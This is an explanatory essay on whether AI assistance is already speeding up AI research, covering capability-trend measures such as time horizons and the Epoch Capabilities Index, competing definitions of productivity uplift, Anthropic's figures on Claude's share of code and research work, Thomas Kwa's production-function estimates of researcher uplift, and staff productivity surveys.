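# Is AI assistance already speeding up AI progress?

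## What would it mean for AI help to bend a capability trend?

For most of the history of AI research, people did all the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Staff at the companies that build the most capable models now hand much of their programming to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code by themselves over many steps. They also use these agents to help run experiments. Each generation of models therefore helps build the next.

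David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, explained on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP why people closely watch AI's role in its own development. AI progress comes from computing power, money, data and skilled labor. If AI systems could supply the labor, progress might become very fast, though Rein allowed that shortages of computing power and data might hold it back even then. Much of the debate concerns full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all of the work without people. Companies have so far had only partial help, and people disagree about whether that help already makes AI improve faster. Answering that question requires a way to measure how fast AI improves.

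### Drawing a capability trend

A capability trend is a chart that plots some measure of AI ability against model release date, with a line through the points. Choosing the measure is hard because an ordinary benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, covers a narrow range of difficulty. Early models score close to zero, and a few years later every new model scores close to the maximum, so the scores no longer show which model is better. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

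One is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably holds a password. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to go on, takes just under an hour. Among the longest is an eight-hour job of making a program for testing stock trades run many times faster. The team then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

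P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The parameter β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

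A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents usually finish well before a person would. The 50% success rate applies across tasks, and the rate on any single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To measure the trend, METR uses only the best model at each date.

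The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)). Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the scores, using models tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks to one another. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, about 145. As a model's rating rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the steeper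 slope.

The two formulas are nearly the same, except that one has log h where the other has C. This is why time horizons curve upward on an ordinary axis while the ECI rises in a roughly straight line. The writer Gregory Lewis (Lewis (2026), in *General capability*) calls the two charts "essentially the same picture" with a transformed vertical axis.

### What a speedup looks like on the chart

Suppose the time horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months. After t months it is

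h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

On an ordinary axis this curve keeps getting steeper, even though the doubling time d stays constant. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. Taking logarithms gives log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. An upward curve on an ordinary axis is therefore not evidence of a speedup, which would appear as a steeper slope on the logarithmic axis.

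If progress runs s times faster, the slope becomes s/d, which is the same as dividing the doubling time d by s. Kwa, West and their co-authors measured a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025 (later fits give shorter ones). At s = 2, the doubling time falls to 3.5 months, and the horizon grows about 11-fold in a year instead of about 3.3-fold. The ECI has no true zero, so one model cannot score "twice as high" as another and doubling times do not apply. For the ECI, s = 2 means gaining twice as many points per year.

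A small speedup is much harder to see than a large one. At s = 1.2, the doubling time falls from 212 days to 177, which is still inside the 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days that Kwa and colleagues gave for the original trend. The new trend line would take seven months to rise a full doubling above the old one at s = 2, but nearly three years at s = 1.2. A full doubling is a reasonable yardstick because METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, put the historical error on a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. The slope is steadier than any single point, since an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's measured horizon. Even so, a modest speedup could continue for a long time before it was clear from the chart.

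Dividing by s also assumes that the line would have stayed straight without the speedup. Lewis doubts that equal distances on either axis represent equal gains in ability. In the ECI, the distances depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted, and benchmark designers keep adjusting their benchmarks to whatever current models find hard. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations, including those that automated AI research might cause, among the method's uses. A change of slope can still be meaningful, but anyone who interprets it as faster research needs a reason to think the measurement scale did not change at the same time.

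### From a faster task to a steeper line

AI help affects a capability trend through several steps, and the effect can shrink at each one. AI speeds up a task, which may make a researcher more productive, which may speed up research as a whole. Faster research may then make capabilities grow faster, and that growth may or may not show up in the published trend.

Making coding faster speeds up a researcher's work by less, because coding is only part of the job. If coding fills half of someone's week and AI makes it five times faster, the same work takes 60% of the time, so the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding would make them twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speedup of the whole. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*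 applied this to AI research, arguing that if AI barely helps with 1% of the workload, that 1% would cap the speedup at 100 times. The same contributor called this oversimplified, since an AI that chose experiments extremely well could partly make up for slowness in carrying them out.

People also change what they do when code takes less effort to produce. They may use code in place of other work, which raises the ceiling, or they may produce code of little value. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity, gives two examples of low-value code from METR: a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and a redo of a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. AI code can also be longer than human code that does the same thing, so counting lines exaggerates the gain.

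Faster researchers may not speed up research as a whole by the same amount, because testing ideas also takes computing power, called experiment compute. A team that writes experiments twice as fast on the same chips may just end up with a longer queue. How much the team gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily extra labor can replace missing computing power, and economists' models of AI progress differ a good deal on this. Some steps also have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a hypothetical robot factory that brings in a crowd of engineers. Productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later, however many arrive, because someone has to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

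Models improve partly because of better methods and partly because companies use more computing power to train them. Faster research directly affects only the methods, so a research speedup (how many times faster research goes) will usually exceed the overall progress speedup (how many times faster capabilities improve). Diminishing returns can widen this gap if researchers find the easy ideas first and each new one takes more effort.

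The last link runs from real capability growth to the published trend line, and delay weakens it. Staff built each newly released model with the help of earlier models, so the chart reflects older tools than the ones they use today. Limited coverage also weakens the link. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When its researchers applied the method elsewhere, they found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Faster progress outside the tested areas would not show up in the trend line. METR also does not measure every notable model, and its tests run out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using.

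All this means that a company can truthfully report a fivefold gain on some task while its trend line barely moves.

### Four meanings of "uplift"

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes four numbers that companies and their critics often treat as a single "productivity uplift" from AI. A hypothetical team shows how much these numbers can differ.

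Four researchers each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 160 hours. Last week they spent 80 of those hours on work other than coding, such as choosing experiments, reading results and attending meetings. They spent another 40 writing code by hand and 40 directing coding agents and checking their output. The agents' code would have taken people 360 hours to write, but two thirds of it was dashboards and spare checks that nobody would have written by hand and that added almost nothing to the research. That leaves 120 hours' worth of useful code from the agents, so the week's useful work comes to 80 + 40 + 120 = 240 hours.

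| Notion | What it asks | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | Without AI, how many times faster would everyone have to work to achieve as much? | 1.5 (240 useful hours of work in 160) |
| Parallel labor acceleration | Without AI, how many times as many people would the team need? | 2 (eight people, if the larger group costs each of them 10 hours a week in coordination) |
| Current-work acceleration | Without AI, how many times longer would exactly last week's work have taken? | 3 (480 hours against 160) |
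| Share of work done by AI | How much of the code did AI write? | 90% (360 of 400 hours' worth) |

Current-work acceleration is twice the serial figure because it counts the dashboards in full. The parallel figure is higher than the serial one because extra colleagues need briefing and have to wait for one another's results, whereas a person who works faster finishes every step sooner, including those that must happen in order. A parallel acceleration of 2 is therefore worth less than a serial acceleration of 2. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imagined companies that have the same total computing power but differ in headcount and working time. They argue that readers who think a company with fewer researchers and less time would achieve much less should expect a company with a great many fast automated researchers to achieve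 much more.

The share of work done by AI is the easiest of the four to publish and the hardest to interpret. For this team, concluding that people are ten times as productive because they write only a tenth of the code would be wrong by a factor of more than six. There is also no settled way to count the hours people spend learning enough about a problem to give an AI useful instructions. Serial labor acceleration, which Kwa calls researcher uplift, fits the chain best because it compares everything researchers achieve with AI against what they would achieve without it.

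### The exact question

The question is whether measured capabilities are already doubling faster than they would have without AI help, while people still do a substantial part of the research.

Measuring the effect of AI help requires a comparison with a world that has the same chips, money and staff but no AI assistance. We have no data from that world, and last year's trend line is only a stand-in. Rein pointed out on AXRP that the money and computing power going into AI have probably been growing exponentially, and the straight line may simply reflect that growth. The line could therefore stay straight despite real AI help if that growth slowed at the same time, or bend without any AI help if investment surged.

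Partial help matters because AI research could accelerate substantially before AI systems can do all of it. METR (2026) argued that Anthropic had missed this possibility in the section on automated research in its February 2026 risk report. Kwa, West and their co-authors had already named the automation of AI research as one of three things that could change the trend's growth rate when they introduced the time horizon. The other two were training models to act more independently and limits on computing power. They thought substantial automation was likely once horizons reached tens of hours.

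## What do the labs report about how much of their work AI does?

AI companies can observe their own work, so their figures are the most direct evidence of how much of it AI now does. Most published figures count code, because software teams automatically record every line that goes into a shared codebase. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and begin with a forecast.

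### The forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions. He didn't specify whose code he meant, and whether the prediction came true depends heavily on that.

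The forecast failed if it is read as covering all the world's code. About six months later, The Information asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates are far enough below the predicted 90% that the grade is probably right.

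The forecast was closer to the truth for Anthropic. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Soon afterwards Amodei told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff pressed. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt compared these statements with what Anthropic employees said privately. Greenblatt estimated that in October 2025 AI wrote around half of merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would have been closer to 90% than to 50% if it included every script that was of any use, even those run once and thrown away. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made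 it.

That month, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told NPR that Claude Code wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025). Anthropic has since published figures of over 80% of merged code for May 2026 and over 90% for September. Amodei's forecast therefore came true for Anthropic's own code at most about a year after the window he had given.

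Figures from elsewhere are less rigorous. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Cherny had not written any code in more than two months, and that leading engineers at OpenAI also had AI write all of theirs. These engineers were describing their own habits, and the heaviest users are the most likely to speak up. Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of the startups in its winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. New startups have little old code for AI to work around, so their figures are weak evidence about large AI companies. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has projected that AI will write 95% of all code within five years.

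### What Anthropic counts

The May figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), is the share of lines of code merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025. Anthropic considers "over 80%" conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated files. Anthropic's leaders had been quoting 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

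The September figure appears in the documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered in October. Greenblatt had argued a year earlier that Anthropic should put the number in an official document, with a definition, because its chief executive had an incentive to make progress look fast. A securities filing partly meets that request, since companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, but it is also meant to help sell shares. The company told investors that a drastic AI-driven acceleration was "imminent", according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

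Anthropic also counts the lines of code merged per engineer per day. This number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 8 times the 2024 level. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that the amended filing gives a third-quarter figure of more than 45 times the 2024 daily average. The table adds two earlier quarters that Kwa took from Anthropic's data.

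| Quarter | Code per engineer, relative to 2024 | Claude's share of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | not published |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | not published |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | over 80% (May) |
| Q3 2026 | over 45 times | over 90% (September) |

Output per engineer rose by about 40% between the first and second quarters, then more than fivefold between the second and third. The two documents may count people differently. The June chart divides by "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored any code in the previous twelve months, while the filing refers to engineers. But the two headcounts would have to differ enormously to explain the second increase.

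Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that the 8-times figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

### Why a share of code is not a speedup

The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't show how much AI has sped up its work. If AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may still write as much by hand as they always did, with AI adding nine lines for each of theirs, so that total output is ten times what it was. Or total output may be unchanged, with engineers typing a tenth of what they used to. That may free them for other work, or they may spend the time checking what the AI wrote. The share could also be 90% at a company whose engineers had become slower.

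If Claude wrote 80% of an output 8 times as large as in 2024, the other 20% was 1.6 times everything that Anthropic's engineers produced that year. If it wrote 90% of an output 45 times as large, the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. People are surely not typing more than four times as much code as before, so either Claude's true share is nearer 98% or the volume of automatically generated files has grown too. Anthropic's figure of "over 90%" is consistent with either explanation.

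A larger problem is that AI changes which code people write. A year after Amodei's forecast, John Gruber accepted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI may well have been writing 90% of all new code by then. But he thought the forecast had missed the main development, which was that people were using AI to make apps, services and libraries that nobody would otherwise have written. Some of that software is valuable and some is disposable. Voege, a startup founder in the NPR report, found AI great for small, single-use tools but had seen no evidence of lasting gains in efficiency. Other engineers in the report described untangling AI-written code from colleagues, or making up AI work to please their managers.

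For these reasons, Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive. Staff at an AI company also have reasons to use AI where it saves no time, such as learning to use it better and testing their own product. One reader objected that good engineering teams are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so if AI wrote 90% of it and productivity had not even doubled, quality must have dropped a lot. The reader would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold. They disagree about how much the extra code is worth, which can't be determined from AI's share of the code. Amodei has described teams as roughly ten times more productive, but has also said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code needs just as many engineers, or more.

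### The share of research that Claude leads

Writing code is only part of AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, uses a broader measure. It reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its own work. Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 model-development tasks. It sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part. A separate Claude evaluator rated each kind on a scale proposed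 by Epoch AI, which resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and leadership to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

No category reached AL5. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, so AI now takes part in nearly everything Anthropic's researchers do.

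The index rose steeply, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but it counts work that has passed a threshold. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed them all past it at once. Claude also rates itself, largely from written records. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor metrics like this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

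Like the share of code, the 26% can't be turned directly into a speedup. If the tasks Claude leads used to fill 26% of staff time and now took none, and AI helped with nothing else, staff would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). But people still supervise those tasks, which lowers the figure, and AI helps with most of the rest, which raises it by an amount the index doesn't measure.

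### Anthropic's tests of research ability

Anthropic's June article also reports several tests of how well Claude does particular parts of research. According to the article, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at choosing what to work on.

The largest gain is on a test of how much a model can speed up code. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness tests. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

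Anthropic cautions against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that specialists have already tuned for months has far less room for improvement. Comparing models on the same starting code is more informative, and the improvement between models is very large. The task is also close to ideal for an AI agent, since it has a fixed goal and every attempt quickly gets a score.

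Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

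Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so a score above 50% does not mean the model is better than the researchers. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% between models is better evidence, but it amounts to winning only about 17 more of the 129 moments, and chance alone could move either percentage by eight or nine points.

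In the third test, Claude ran a whole project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score ran from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached roughly 23% after about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, reached 97%.

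The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. At $22.50 an hour, this kind of labor is cheap for an AI company. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A method can do very well on one measure in one setting but be of little use elsewhere, and finding out takes more research.

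Anthropic also reports that, in everyday work, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, although a Claude model judges what counts as success. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken a person two to three days. As Claude produces code faster, human review of the code has become a new bottleneck.

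These results all show what Claude can do on a given task. Working out how much faster researchers work also requires knowing how much those tasks matter to the job as a whole. Thomas Kwa addressed this problem in July 2026, starting from Anthropic's figure of 8 times as much code.

### From 8 times the code to researcher uplift

Kwa treats a researcher as someone who produces two things, code and everything else: thinking, designing experiments, reading results, talking to colleagues. A production function, the standard economic tool for this kind of problem, then describes how the two combine into research. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

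Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI does nothing to speed up the other work. N then stays the same while C grows by a factor M, and researcher uplift U is

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Researchers would get as much done as if they worked 2.83 times faster at everything.

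This is well above the 1.78 that Amdahl's law gives for an eightfold speedup on half of the week's work. Kwa's figure is higher because researchers change their mix of tasks. They write 8 times as much code for the same amount of other work, and the Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the extra code can partly substitute for other work. For example, they might run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

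The choice of β matters a lot. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is about the median of what people find reasonable when asked, but is very uncertain about it. Uplift exceeds 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding, because the cube root of 8 is 2. At 30% it would be about 1.9, and at 60% about 3.5.

### Why the elasticity hardly matters at 8

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how easily code can replace other research work. Kwa relaxes this assumption by using a more general function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity, σ, measures how easily code and other research work can replace each other. When σ is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1, and higher values make substitution easier.

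Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, their uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g. But code output grows by g multiplied by the change in time spent coding, and the model determines how researchers would reallocate their time for any given g and σ. Working that through gives

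M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For any value of σ, the two equations together give both g and U. When σ is 2 and β is 0.5, for instance, the uplift is (g + 1)/2, and setting M to 8 gives a coding speedup of 4.8 and an uplift of 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are remarkably similar:

| Elasticity σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
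| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers with fast coding tools shift their time to whatever is holding them back. Code output could then have grown eightfold only if coding had become extremely fast, which would have freed nearly half the week for other work. When code is a good replacement, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce eight times the code. In both cases, they are a little under three times as productive.

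The near-perfect agreement is partly luck. For values of σ close to 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The part in square brackets is zero when ln M = 2, which means M = e², or about 7.39. At M = 8, the number Anthropic published, it is only 0.08, so the elasticity has almost no effect on the result.

Kwa also uses the eightfold increase in code to argue that code can't be a strict complement to other research. If σ were 0 and coding took half of researchers' time, even infinitely fast coding would only let them double their other work, so they would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, let alone 8 times as much. Kwa thinks it's reasonable to assume that coding is less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of people's time, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. The argument assumes that researchers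 divide their time sensibly. Someone who was sure that other work is the bottleneck could instead conclude that people are writing code they don't need.

### When AI helps most with the least important code

AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script more than writing the core of a training system. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds, and assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If AI made writing low-stakes code 8 times faster, it would make writing high-stakes code only twice as fast. Kwa also assumes that the two kinds are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5.

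The estimated uplift ranges from 2.33, if 90% of coding time used to go to low-stakes code, to 2.66, if 30% did. Kwa rules out shares below 30% because they would require AI to speed up low-stakes code more than 45-fold, and shares above 90% because they would mean that researchers had spent almost no coding time on things like code review and large experiments. Both uplift figures are below 2.83 because Anthropic's count treats every line equally, while most of the new lines are low-stakes. At an uplift of 2.33, there is 8 times as much code as before, but it is worth only about 5.4 times as much. This version is also more sensitive to its assumptions. Changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code from 0.5 to 2 can move the estimate by up to 17% in either direction, compared with 3% in the simpler model.

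Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The uplift could be higher, because the calculation assumes AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic had said in April that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa considers this consistent with the estimate, because overall progress also depends on computing power.

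### How much is the extra code worth?

Uplift in the basic model is a square root, so it falls below 2 if those 8 lines are worth less than 4 of the old kind. Kwa considers three ways this could happen.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten of the open-source developers worked both with and without AI, and their finished contributions were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Dividing by Kwa's rough middle value of 1.83 reduces 8 times the code to about 4.4 times, and lowers the range for mixed code to between 1.84 and 2.08, right at the threshold. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones Anthropic had then. So the later rise from 2.5 to 8 should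 mostly reflect more functionality. Kwa isn't confident about this, because people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which can let it grow longer than it needs to be.

The extra functionality may also be worth very little. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic would never have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of work overstates the gain. In the CES model, each additional line is worth less than the one before, which corrects for some of this. Kwa also suggests a lower limit on the value of such code. Most people get a speedup of less than 25 times on it and still choose to spend their time on it, so code of this kind that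 would take an hour to write by hand should be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of the code they would otherwise write. This limit is low, and it again assumes that people choose well.

People may spend more time writing code with AI than the research justifies, because it is often fun or convenient, or because company policy encourages it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, but expects verbosity to stay roughly constant.

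Kwa thinks uplift is unlikely to be below 2, because that would take very large effects of these kinds. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, considers a twofold uplift plausible but objects to drawing so much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose, and about half of what remains has almost no value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much useful code. The basic model then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Neither of Rush's adjustments is extreme, and the verbosity figure is lower than Kwa's own. Rush also gives more weight than Kwa to the question of whom the figure covers. Anthropic's count includes contributors across the company, so if the people who build its products have gained more than its researchers, research has sped up by less than the average suggests.

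An uplift between 1.5 and 3 for the second quarter seems a fair reading of this exchange. The third quarter is much harder to interpret, because the elasticity, σ, affects the estimate for a 45-fold increase in code, though it didn't for an 8-fold increase. The uplift is 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1, and 12.2 if it is 2. Coding would have to be about 550 times faster per hour and take up only 4% of the week at the low end, or 23 times faster and take up nearly all of the week at the high end. Even the middle value would mean that researcher uplift had more than doubled in three months, and it seems more likely that much of the new code is worth little. A survey of how Anthropic's researchers now divide their week between coding and other work would rule out much of that range.

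## How much faster do AI researchers say they work?

Kwa had to infer researcher uplift from counts of code. In surveys, staff can estimate it directly and include reading, planning and other work that doesn't show up in a codebase. But they have to imagine how their recent work would have gone without AI. Some haven't worked without it for months, and people have badly misjudged this before.

### Anthropic's survey of August 2025

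Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put these figures at 28% and 20% for a year earlier. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

For almost every kind of task, staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more, so most of the gain came from higher output. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written. Gains were smallest in design and planning, which staff tended to do themselves. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

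Respondents also estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. This extra work included interactive dashboards, documentation and small fixes to annoying code. If the 27% and the 59% of work done with Claude are both shares of output, the extra work made up about 16% of everything they produced (27% of 59%). Someone who is 50% more productive produces 150 units of work instead of 100, and about 24 of the 150 would be extra work. If that work had no value, the gain would shrink from 50% to about 26%. It surely has some value, but respondents were not asked to estimate how much.

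Anthropic pointed out that the 50% figure roughly agreed with a 67% rise in merged pull requests (accepted changes to shared code) per engineer when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But that is another count of code, so it doesn't show how valuable the code was. The sample was also far from random. About half of the respondents replied to posts on Slack, the company's messaging system, and the rest replied to direct requests, which 31% of recipients answered. Their answers weren't anonymous, and they work for the company that sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledged these problems and added that people may misremember how productive they were a year earlier.

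### Small surveys for new models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a February report on the model's abilities and risks, includes productivity estimates from 16 staff members. The estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, meaning twice as productive, and a mean of 152%. Because the group was so small, the single 700% answer raised the mean from about 115% to 152%.

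The survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, also had fewer than 20 respondents, who were heavy users of Claude. Their median reported gain was also 100%, but their mean was above 200%. The average gain was therefore lower for the newer, better model, but samples this small are probably too noisy to show a change from one model to the next.

Also in February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The 16 employees reported far larger speedups, but both estimates may be right, because a company can speed up much less than its individual staff do.

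### The 4x poll

The next figure, from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, was much higher. Technical staff put their productivity gain at around 4x, compared with having no AI. Anthropic took the result seriously and considered it consistent with its own experience of the model, but warned that gains on individual tasks don't speed up research by the same amount. It did not give the wording of the question.

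Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that outsiders could not tell what the number meant. The straightforward reading is a serial labor acceleration of 4, meaning that AI would be helping as much as if everyone worked four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely. If it were true, Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that can automate coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years.

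Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55x for all work and 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had little confidence in either number, but believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the speedup closer to 1.5x than to 4x. That belief came partly from private conversations, so outsiders can't check it. They couldn't check the poll either, and it was nearly the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was speeding up AI research.

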